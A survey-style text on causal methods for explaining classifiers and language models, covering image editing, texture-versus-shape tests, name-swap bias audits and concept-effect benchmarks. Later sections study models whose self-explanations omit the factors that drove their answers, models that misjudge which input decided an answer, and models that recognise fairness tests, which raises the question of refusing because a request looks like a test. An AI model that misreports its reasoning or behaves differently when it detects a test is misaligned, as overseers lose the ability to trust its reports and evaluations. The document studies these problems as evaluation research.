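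Automatic checkers also accept bad edits. Suppose a checker accepts 100 edits, 20 of them are faulty, and the classifier's answer changes in 30 cases. Among the 80 sound edits, the answer could have changed in as few as 10 (12.5%) or as many as 30 (37.5%). In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) calculates an upper limit this way, using an audit of accepted edits to estimate how many are faulty.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests of the editing method. Changing the object's class should have a large effect on the classifier's output, and changing something known to be irrelevant should have almost none. Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, though they could still be wrong if the method passes both.

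### When one property causes another

Sometimes it is unclear what should stay fixed. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) discusses a set of portraits in which the older people are mostly men. An image-editing model trained on these portraits may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. That is a mistake, because ageing doesn't change a person's gender. But ageing turns hair grey, so an edit that leaves her hair brown may be unrealistic.

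Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 to its score for wrinkles and 0.4 for grey hair. Ageing the face while keeping the hair brown raises the score by 0.5. Letting the hair turn grey as well raises it by 0.9 in total. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the effect age has by changing hair colour. An investigator can make both edits and report which properties each one held fixed.

Pan and Bareinboim proved that images and their labels don't determine how a person would have looked if one property had been different, even when it is known which properties cause which. Their method instead keeps the features that the user cares about consistent with the causal relationships. The theorems matter most for questions about the world, such as how a woman in a photo would look at 70. An investigator who only wants to know how a model responds to wrinkles and brown hair can show it an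 image with both, whether or not ageing would produce that combination.

Some properties can't be separated by any edit. Nobody can make a scarlet square stop being red while keeping it scarlet.

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses statistical tests instead of editing images. People first label the images with features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the tests then identify which features could be causes of the model's output. The tests may show that a feature is a cause or that it only shares a hidden common cause with the output, or they may be inconclusive. The method allows features to cause one another, but it needs labelled images and assumes that every causal connection produces a statistical association.

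### When edited images are unlike real ones

A classifier may respond to traces of the editing instead of the property the investigator meant to change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured this by giving the editor that removed objects a separate instruction to preserve the image. On 500 images, removing an object changed one model's answer 9.4% of the time, and the edit meant to preserve the image changed it 3.6% of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Removing objects had a real effect, but a changed answer in any one case could easily come from the editing itself.

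*Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A detector of AI-generated images rated pictures with one inserted or removed object as less artificial than unedited pictures that had gone through the same image-processing network. The detector was responding to traces of the processing. Without the processed but unedited pictures for comparison, its scores would have looked like evidence that it detected the edits.

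Alavi recommends a placebo that uses the same operation as a closer comparison. For example, an investigator testing whether a beach background matters could replace one beach with another as the placebo. Real photographs, like those of the toys on the turntable, avoid the problem but are practical for few properties.

The size of the edit also matters. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, small fixed steps barely changed the image and large ones made it unrealistic, so the method adjusts the limit on edit size for each image.

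### Choosing what to test

Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that their method can only test a property that someone has already thought of. Several systems now suggest properties to test. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent writes hypotheses about a classifier, runs experiments and revises them. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) ranks many attributes by their effect on a classifier's score.

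Alavi's system compares descriptions of images that an image classifier gets wrong, or is unsure about, with descriptions of images that it classifies correctly and confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, and the system tests them with edits. The system looks for misleading features of the context, such as backgrounds, and discards properties of the object itself, so it would be a poor way to discover that a classifier tells cats from dogs by their fur.

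Testing candidate properties one at a time can also miss a cause. The model that answers "yes" to anything red or square would still answer "yes" to a red square if only its color or only its shape were changed. Alavi shows that the same thing can happen when two misleading features together outweigh the correct one. *Explaining in Diffusion* also edits attributes jointly, which can reveal such cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly, with 190 pairs for 20 properties.

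## Do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

A classifier could recognise a cat by its outline or by the texture of its fur. Since 2018, researchers have altered thousands of images to find out which matters more, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Most of the dispute is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Researchers usually test ResNet-50, a CNN trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet.

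### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared two hypotheses. One was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The other was that CNNs rely more on textures, such as fur and skin, than on an object's overall shape.

The first experiments removed cues from images. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes, which have no texture, and worse still on line drawings. But the networks were trained on photographs, not pictures like these, so either the missing texture or the unfamiliar style of the images could explain the errors.

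They therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture pointed to different answers. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. It labelled the repainted version "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no cat was among its top three answers.

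Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose a category. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
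|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

They concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. The bias was weaker when they instead created the conflict between shape and texture by filling a silhouette with a texture, so its size depends partly on how the images are made.

Networks of the same design can learn to favor shape if they are trained on different images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

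### Where the bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. ResNet-50 and AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which suggested that texture bias came from training on ImageNet.

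One cause of the bias toward texture was random cropping, a common training step that shows the network a different piece of a photograph each time and often cuts off part of the object's outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

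Hermann and colleagues also reported that the original network's answer matched the shape in 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture in 48.4%. It matched neither in the other 40%, so the shape-bias ratio describes only three-fifths of the network's answers. They could also extract more information about shape from the network's later layers than its answers reflected, so a network can represent an object's shape without making much use of it.

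### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, returned to removing cues, this time from ordinary photographs. They used three main alterations:

- **Patch shuffling** cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the object's overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts, which they call local shape.
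- **Smoothing** averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This blurs fine detail such as fur but keeps most of the strong edges.
- **Greyscale** removes colour.

They tested networks and 20 people on 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
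|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They then tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is its accuracy on the original photographs, its mean accuracy was 0.24 with local shape disrupted and 0.62 with texture smoothed. It relied more on local shape than on texture for 88.0% of the classes. Local shape mattered unusually little for some classes, including zebras, spider's webs and stone walls. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

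This comparison is weakened because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape. Removing more of the texture might have done more damage. The researchers repeated some tests with a different blur, which left 35% of the texture, and found similar patterns, but that blur also removed a third of the shape.

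Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same seams on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy when only the seams were added and 7% when the squares were shuffled. Shuffling does further damage, but the seams alone could account for about half of the loss. A similar problem led Geirhos and colleagues to give up on silhouettes.

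### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that the earlier test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The "textures" also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as the contours of chairs in a picture of a boat. Style transfer spread them over the background too, so more of the image matched the texture's category. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each object's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

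They also argue that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may not be the one it depends on more in ordinary photographs. The network might follow that cue because it is more conspicuous in these images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the images. Agreement between people was 0.73 when they named the shapes but 0.29 when they named the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they named the correct shape in 4% of cases and the correct texture in 21%. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

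Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression study too, for not fully accounting for fine-scale texture. Their own test uses ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. It scores each cue by the rank r of the correct label in the network's list of answers, averaged over N images:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

A first place is therefore worth 1 and a second place is worth ½. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This is evidence against a strong texture bias. However, the researchers chose the categories and images to make the two cues about equally recognisable, and a different selection could have shifted the balance.

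### Do the two tests contradict each other?

Part of the disagreement is about words. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with an object's overall shape, and accepted that a texture can contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a pattern of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count small-scale contours as local shape. In their test, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when 3 × 3 shuffling disrupted the overall shape. Both studies therefore suggest that this network depends little on how an object's parts fit together. They disagree about whether to call the smaller structures it needs texture or shape.

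The tests also measure different things. A cue-conflict test measures which cue wins when the two disagree, while a suppression test measures how much worse the network does when one is missing. A single model can give both results. Suppose a classifier gives a category 3 points if it detects the right shape and 2 points for the right texture, or 4 if the texture covers the background as well. It names the leading category only if that category has more than 2.5 points:

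| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without its texture | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without its shape | 2 | 0 | none |
| Cat with elephant skin on its body only | 3 | 2 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin over the whole image | 3 | 4 | elephant |

The suppression test shows that this classifier relies on shape more than texture, yet it follows texture when the two conflict and the texture covers the whole image. Both results are correct, but "biased towards texture" would poorly describe how the classifier recognises ordinary cats.

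Experiments on colour show the same difference between a missing cue and a misleading one. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, tested networks on greyscale images and on images with the wrong colours, such as blue strawberries. Networks with ordinary training did worse in greyscale than in the original colours, and worse still with the wrong colours.

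Suppressing a cue can also make it seem less important than it is when another cue is enough by itself, as with the model that outputs "yes" for anything red or square. So although ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, it may still have relied heavily on texture in the original photographs.

No single figure is likely to hold for every classification, because the useful property depends on which classes are being told apart. As Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, texture distinguishes a zebra from a horse, while shape distinguishes a zebra from a car painted with zebra stripes. The property a model uses also depends on its training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

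These scores are averages, so they also don't explain any single answer. Comparing the cat with elephant skin to the original photograph shows that the repainting changed ResNet-50's answer, but texture may not be the only cause, because the repainting also changed the colours and the background.

### Newer networks and vision-language models

The suppression results suggest that training matters at least as much as a network's basic design. Modern training raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after 6 × 6 shuffling from 28% to 62%. The vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can combine information from distant ones, did about as well as this retrained CNN. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

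Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested overall shape without removing texture or setting it against shape. They generated sets of 16 square patches that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time:

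| Network | Both images correct |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images and text | 77.8% |

The second and fourth networks have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this difference. Doshi and colleagues also found that training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias on the cue-conflict test but had little or no effect on this score. Such training may mainly teach a network to ignore texture, which raises its shape bias even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. The same doubt applies to any study that measures progress by shape bias, as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) does for networks whose training images imitate the development of human vision.

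There is better evidence that models trained on images and text use shape more than a standard ResNet-50 does. The suppression test and the rearranged patches both support this, and Kim and colleagues found that several versions of CLIP relied more on shape than on texture in their test.

The shape bias of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can depend on the prompt. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict images to many such models and found shape biases of about 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of categories. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues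 told them to ignore shape. An explanation of a vision-language model's answer may therefore have to mention the prompt as well as the image. The models Gavrikov and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4V, are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Tests that pit words against colours give some support to the worry about conspicuous cues. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which the name of one colour appears in ink of another. Eight models, including CLIP and Qwen2-VL, overwhelmingly went by the word. But in more realistic images, such as a green "STOP" sign or a red Wi-Fi icon labelled "CONNECTED", CLIP went by the word when text dominated the image and by the colour when an icon or a strongly coloured area did. An investigator could measure this effect by gradually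 enlarging the word and recording when the answer changes.

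## Which property of a text moves a language model?

A word has several properties, just as a patch of an image does. Suppose a large language model, a program trained on text to write and answer questions, rejects a job application. An attribution gives its highest score to the applicant's first name, Lakisha. In the United States, the name suggests that she is a Black woman, and it may also suggest her age and her parents' income. The model also divides the name, like all text, into a series of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Any of these properties could have led to the rejection, and the score doesn't show which.

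### How name-swap audits work

An auditor can replace the name with another, such as Emily, and run the model again. The method comes from labour economics. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with names common among White Americans got about 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with names common among Black Americans.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a later version of this design to test 14 language models. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they wrote four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs that get different answers affect the racial gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-associated name got a "yes" in 953 pairs,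 and only the Black-associated name did in 443. The gap in favour of White-associated names was therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 pairs = 2.1 percentage points

The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, either had no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to make models behave well reversed the bias, but they didn't test this explanation, and only one of their models is from before 2024.

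Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who found several gaps below one percentage point, if the gaps in recent models are also small. In the rankings, the order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as any demographic difference. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average.

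Vohra and Ravikiran also describe a mistake they nearly made in one check, where rewording the instructions seemed to put Black-associated names 0.32 points behind. Those names happened to be on weaker applications, and on shared applications the rewording changed the racial gap by only about 0.01 points.

Earlier audits disagree too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews one audit in which Black women got the least favourable advice and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White-sounding female names.

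### What else changes with a name

Even a clear average gap doesn't explain why a particular verdict changed. In tests by Gao and colleagues, swapping the name changed the answer of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in 3,643 pairs (15%). The model favoured Black-associated names overall, but in about 1,460 of those pairs only the White-associated name got a "yes". Either other properties of the names mattered, or the model favoured different races for different jobs.

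Auditors use many names so that the peculiarities of individual names average out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same race the same surname. But averaging doesn't remove a property that differs systematically between the groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that names used to signal race also signal socioeconomic status.

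To see the problem, take three imaginary models that respond to different properties of a name:

| Applicant's name | Responds to ethnicity | Responds to class | Responds to number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, middle-class, one token | yes | yes | yes |
| Black-associated, working-class, three tokens | no | no | no |
| Black-associated, middle-class, one token | no | yes | yes |
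| White-associated, working-class, one token | yes | no | yes |
| White-associated, middle-class, three tokens | yes | yes | no |

An audit that uses only names like those in the top two rows finds the same gap in all three models, but the models differ in the remaining rows.

The token column is plausible because names associated with different groups can differ in how they are split into tokens, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*. A model may read "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. Among 7,469 fairly common first names, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token for at least one of 12 tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. Differences in the names' frequency and length didn't fully explain the gap.

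Nayeem and Rafiei then paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same ethnic and gender group, matched for frequency and length. Partway through the models' processing, the single-token names on average made favourable words such as "excellent" more likely in assessments of fellowship applicants. By the end, this difference had shrunk, and a similar one for hiring had reversed. The number of tokens is therefore related to how models process a name, but this is weak evidence that it changes verdicts. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokens alone cause the differences, because how often a name appeared in the training data could affect both the number of tokens and how models process the name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) linked both demographic associations and the number of tokens to how models treat names.

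### Names, dialects and labels

If a model responds to race itself, different ways of signalling race should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. They chose questions whose correct answers didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", and measured how each signal shifted the answers.

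The same kind of signal produced almost the same shifts for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98. When the race was the same but the kind of signal differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions.

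Three lists of names gave nearly identical results. Repeating a name audit with new names can therefore make its findings look more general than they are.

Dialect provides the best evidence that something other than race can produce an apparent racial gap. When Tonneau and colleagues asked one model, OLMo-2, to guess users' race, it never guessed "Black" from the dialect. Yet dialect affected OLMo-2's advice more than the advice of the other two models. OLMo-2 may have been responding to grammar or reading level. The guesses don't prove this, because information can affect a model's advice without affecting its guesses. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the model's guess about race predicted them in seven.

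### Can race or gender be switched alone?

Names matched for number of tokens could separate the effect of race from the effect of token count. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that some of the other properties can't be separated even in principle, because they are part of what race or sex is.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to the competitive ones. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, represents the case with sex (S) affecting both the choice of department (D) and admission (A):

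- D = f(S)
- A = g(S, D)

To find the direct effect of sex, an investigator imagines sending every application to the same department and changing only the applicant's recorded sex. This requires modularity, the assumption that one causal relationship can change while the others stay the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the diagram treats sex as a bodily trait that causes social facts such as the choice of department. They hold that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, holding them fixed while switching sex is like trying to keep a square scarlet while changing its color from red to something else. They think most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake.

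Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends the tests by pointing out that many of them change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than anyone's race. An experimenter can do that without deciding whether race itself can be changed. But Weinberger accepts that whether something counts as a signal of race depends on sociology and on judgements about what is wrong with discrimination, as well as on causal facts.

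This narrows the disagreement between the two sides. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* criticises such studies but accepts that tests of discrimination are possible. It argues that these tests need theories of what race is and what counts as fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state either.

The defence works especially well for language models, because changing a name in a file changes only text and nothing about a person. People can still disagree about how to describe the result. Suppose a model scores a file lower when it has the name Lakisha, because its training texts associate the name with poor neighbourhoods. One auditor might treat class as a separate cause, adjust for it and report no racial bias. Another might reply that an association with poverty is part of how society treats Black people, so the adjustment removes some of the discrimination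 that the audit was meant to find. Both could still agree on how the model would respond to every name. An auditor can avoid some of the confusion by reporting which names and signals changed the verdict before calling the result an effect of race.

### Estimating a concept's effect from rewritten texts

A name is easy to replace, but a concept such as work experience or poor service can run through a whole text. To measure how such a concept affects the model's score for one text (its causal concept effect), someone has to rewrite the text so that only that concept changes, then compare the scores of the two versions.

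Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. The editors changed or removed the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter. Making the waiter friendly raises the overall rating from four stars to five.

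Abraham and colleagues used the rewritten reviews to check methods that estimate a concept's effect without such rewrites. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired combination of opinions and compares the model's score for it with the score for the original review.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark from longer texts about job applicants, patients, and nurses at risk of violence. They wrote equations for how the concepts affect one another, then had GPT-4o turn each set of concept values into a text of about 300 words. To make a counterfactual, they changed one concept, used the equations to update the concepts that depend on it, and generated the text again with the same outline and the same invented author.

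They compared each method's estimates with the actual changes in five models' predictions, using two measures. The error is 0 for a perfect estimate. The order score shows how often a method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect on a prediction, with 1 as the best score. These are some of the averages:

| How the method estimates the effect | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
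| Finds a similar text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Finds a similar text, using general-purpose text comparison | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Asks a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |

On CEBaB, rewriting texts with a language model had worked better than finding similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing existing texts, and language models imitate such edits well. The two benchmarks also treat related concepts differently. In LIBERTy's data on job applicants, gender affects the hiring outcome only through things like education and work experience, so switching an applicant's gender can change those too, whereas swapping only the name in the text does not.

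In the same benchmark, switching gender changed GPT-4o's predictions about job applicants by 0.21 on average, about half as much as for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on this data. Toker and colleagues think GPT-4o's later training reduced its sensitivity to demographic concepts. But the 0.21 may include GPT-4o's response to altered experience or education, so it doesn't show how much the model responds to gender alone.

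### Do models cite the concepts that influence them?

A language model can also name a property when it explains its own answer, but the explanation can be misleading. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

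To test this more generally, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question to change or remove one at a time. They collected 50 answers with explanations for each version and calculated two numbers for every concept C:

- causal effect: the average of D(P(answer | C changed) ‖ P(answer | original)) over the possible changes
- implied effect: the proportion of explanations that present C as an influence

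D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across a question's concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined". In this table, "cited" is the implied effect as a percentage:

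| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited | GPT-4o: effect | Cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect. All three models almost always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the question was rewritten to leave out the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models to avoid judging people by social group. If so, the explanations left out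 a safeguard here, though in other cases they left out a bias.

The average scores on 30 such questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. With so few questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain, and all three are now old. The examples are stronger evidence, because they show which concept was missing from an explanation.

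Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts that are each enough to produce the answer, as with the model that answers "yes" to anything red or square. An explanation that correctly cites those concepts then looks unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts together.

### Can a model tell which input decided its answer?

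In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked which of two inputs an answer depended on, a simpler question than which concept mattered. They tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

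In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. They also had to say what they would have answered from each input alone. Javadov and colleagues then gave them each input alone and compared the answers:

| What was enough to produce the answer | According to the models | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
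| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models often described an answer as depending on one input when it needed both.

The models were worse at predicting the effect of an input they hadn't seen. Given only the summary or only the poster, a typical model predicted that the other would change its answer in 9.6% of cases, but the answer changed in 70.1%. Part of this gap comes from a strict test that counted any difference in the list of genres as a change. Under a more lenient test, the answer still changed in 62.9% of cases. Models were usually right when they said they lacked enough information, but they said so for only 13.9% of the answers that later changed.

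The original prompt told models that repeating their answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing this hint raised the predicted rate of change from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still too low in most tests. Asking for an explanation also changed some of the answers, so the explanations may not describe how a model answers when it isn't asked for one.

The models' explanations contained some accurate information. In a small test with driving scenes, the models saw two sets of camera views, only one of which contained the evidence for the answer. When their explanations picked out one set, it was the right one 97.3% of the time. The researchers also tried to infer the decisive set by checking which one reproduced the answer by itself, and this method was right 86.9% of the time. Javadov and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Mayne and colleagues, which found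 that models' explanations help predict their answers to related questions.

An explanation can correctly name the input that caused a decision without identifying which property of that input mattered. If a model correctly reports that a poster led it to answer "horror", the cause could be the dark colours, a frightened face or the lettering of the title. A 2026 study by Nemitz and colleagues comes closer to testing this. According to Javadov and colleagues, the study asked vision-language models to state the rule they would use for a decision and found that the models systematically broke that rule.

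### Harm or signs of a test?

Safety tests have the same problem. If a model refuses a dangerous request during a test, it may be responding to the danger or to signs that the request is a test.

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran contains a similar case. The models always gave equal rankings to four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. When asked what the task was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal rankings to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called that a test of fairness just as often. Nearly identical applications and signs of a test always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which led to the equal rankings.

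The models' answers about whether they noticed a test are also unreliable. For better-disguised rankings, they chose "fairness test" from a list of options 70% of the time, but suggested it in their own words only 2% of the time.

To find out whether a model refuses a request because it is dangerous or because it looks like a test, an investigator could write a dangerous request and a harmless one, each in a version that looks like a test and a version that looks like ordinary use. If the model refuses the dangerous request only when it looks like a test, the signs of a test are at least part of the cause. If it also refuses the harmless request when that looks like a test, the danger may have no effect on its decision.

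## Can a model's internals show which property it used?

If a model refuses a dangerous request, its behaviour may not show whether it responded to the danger or to signs of a test. Someone with access to the model could look for both properties in its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce as it processes an input. But finding a property there doesn't show that the model used it. Three claims are easy to confuse:

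- The model encodes the property, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations.
- An internal variable tracks the property. The variable could be one neuron or a combination of several, and it changes when this property changes but not when others do.
- The output depends on that variable, so changing the variable can change the output.

A model that responds only to squares might also calculate how red an image is without using the result. One of its variables would then track colour, even though its answer depends only on shape.

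### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To test for red, an investigator:

1. runs the model on many images, some red and some not, and records the activations in one layer;
2. trains the probe to predict from these activations whether each image is red;
3. measures the probe's accuracy on new images.

Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and answer "red" if the total is high enough.

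A successful probe shows that the model encodes something that predicts red. It doesn't show that the model's output depends on that information, because probing doesn't use the output. A probe could identify colour perfectly in the model that responds only to squares. A successful probe may not even show that the model tracks redness, because if all the red images are also dark, the probe could be using darkness. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes, like saliency maps, as clues that need causal tests.

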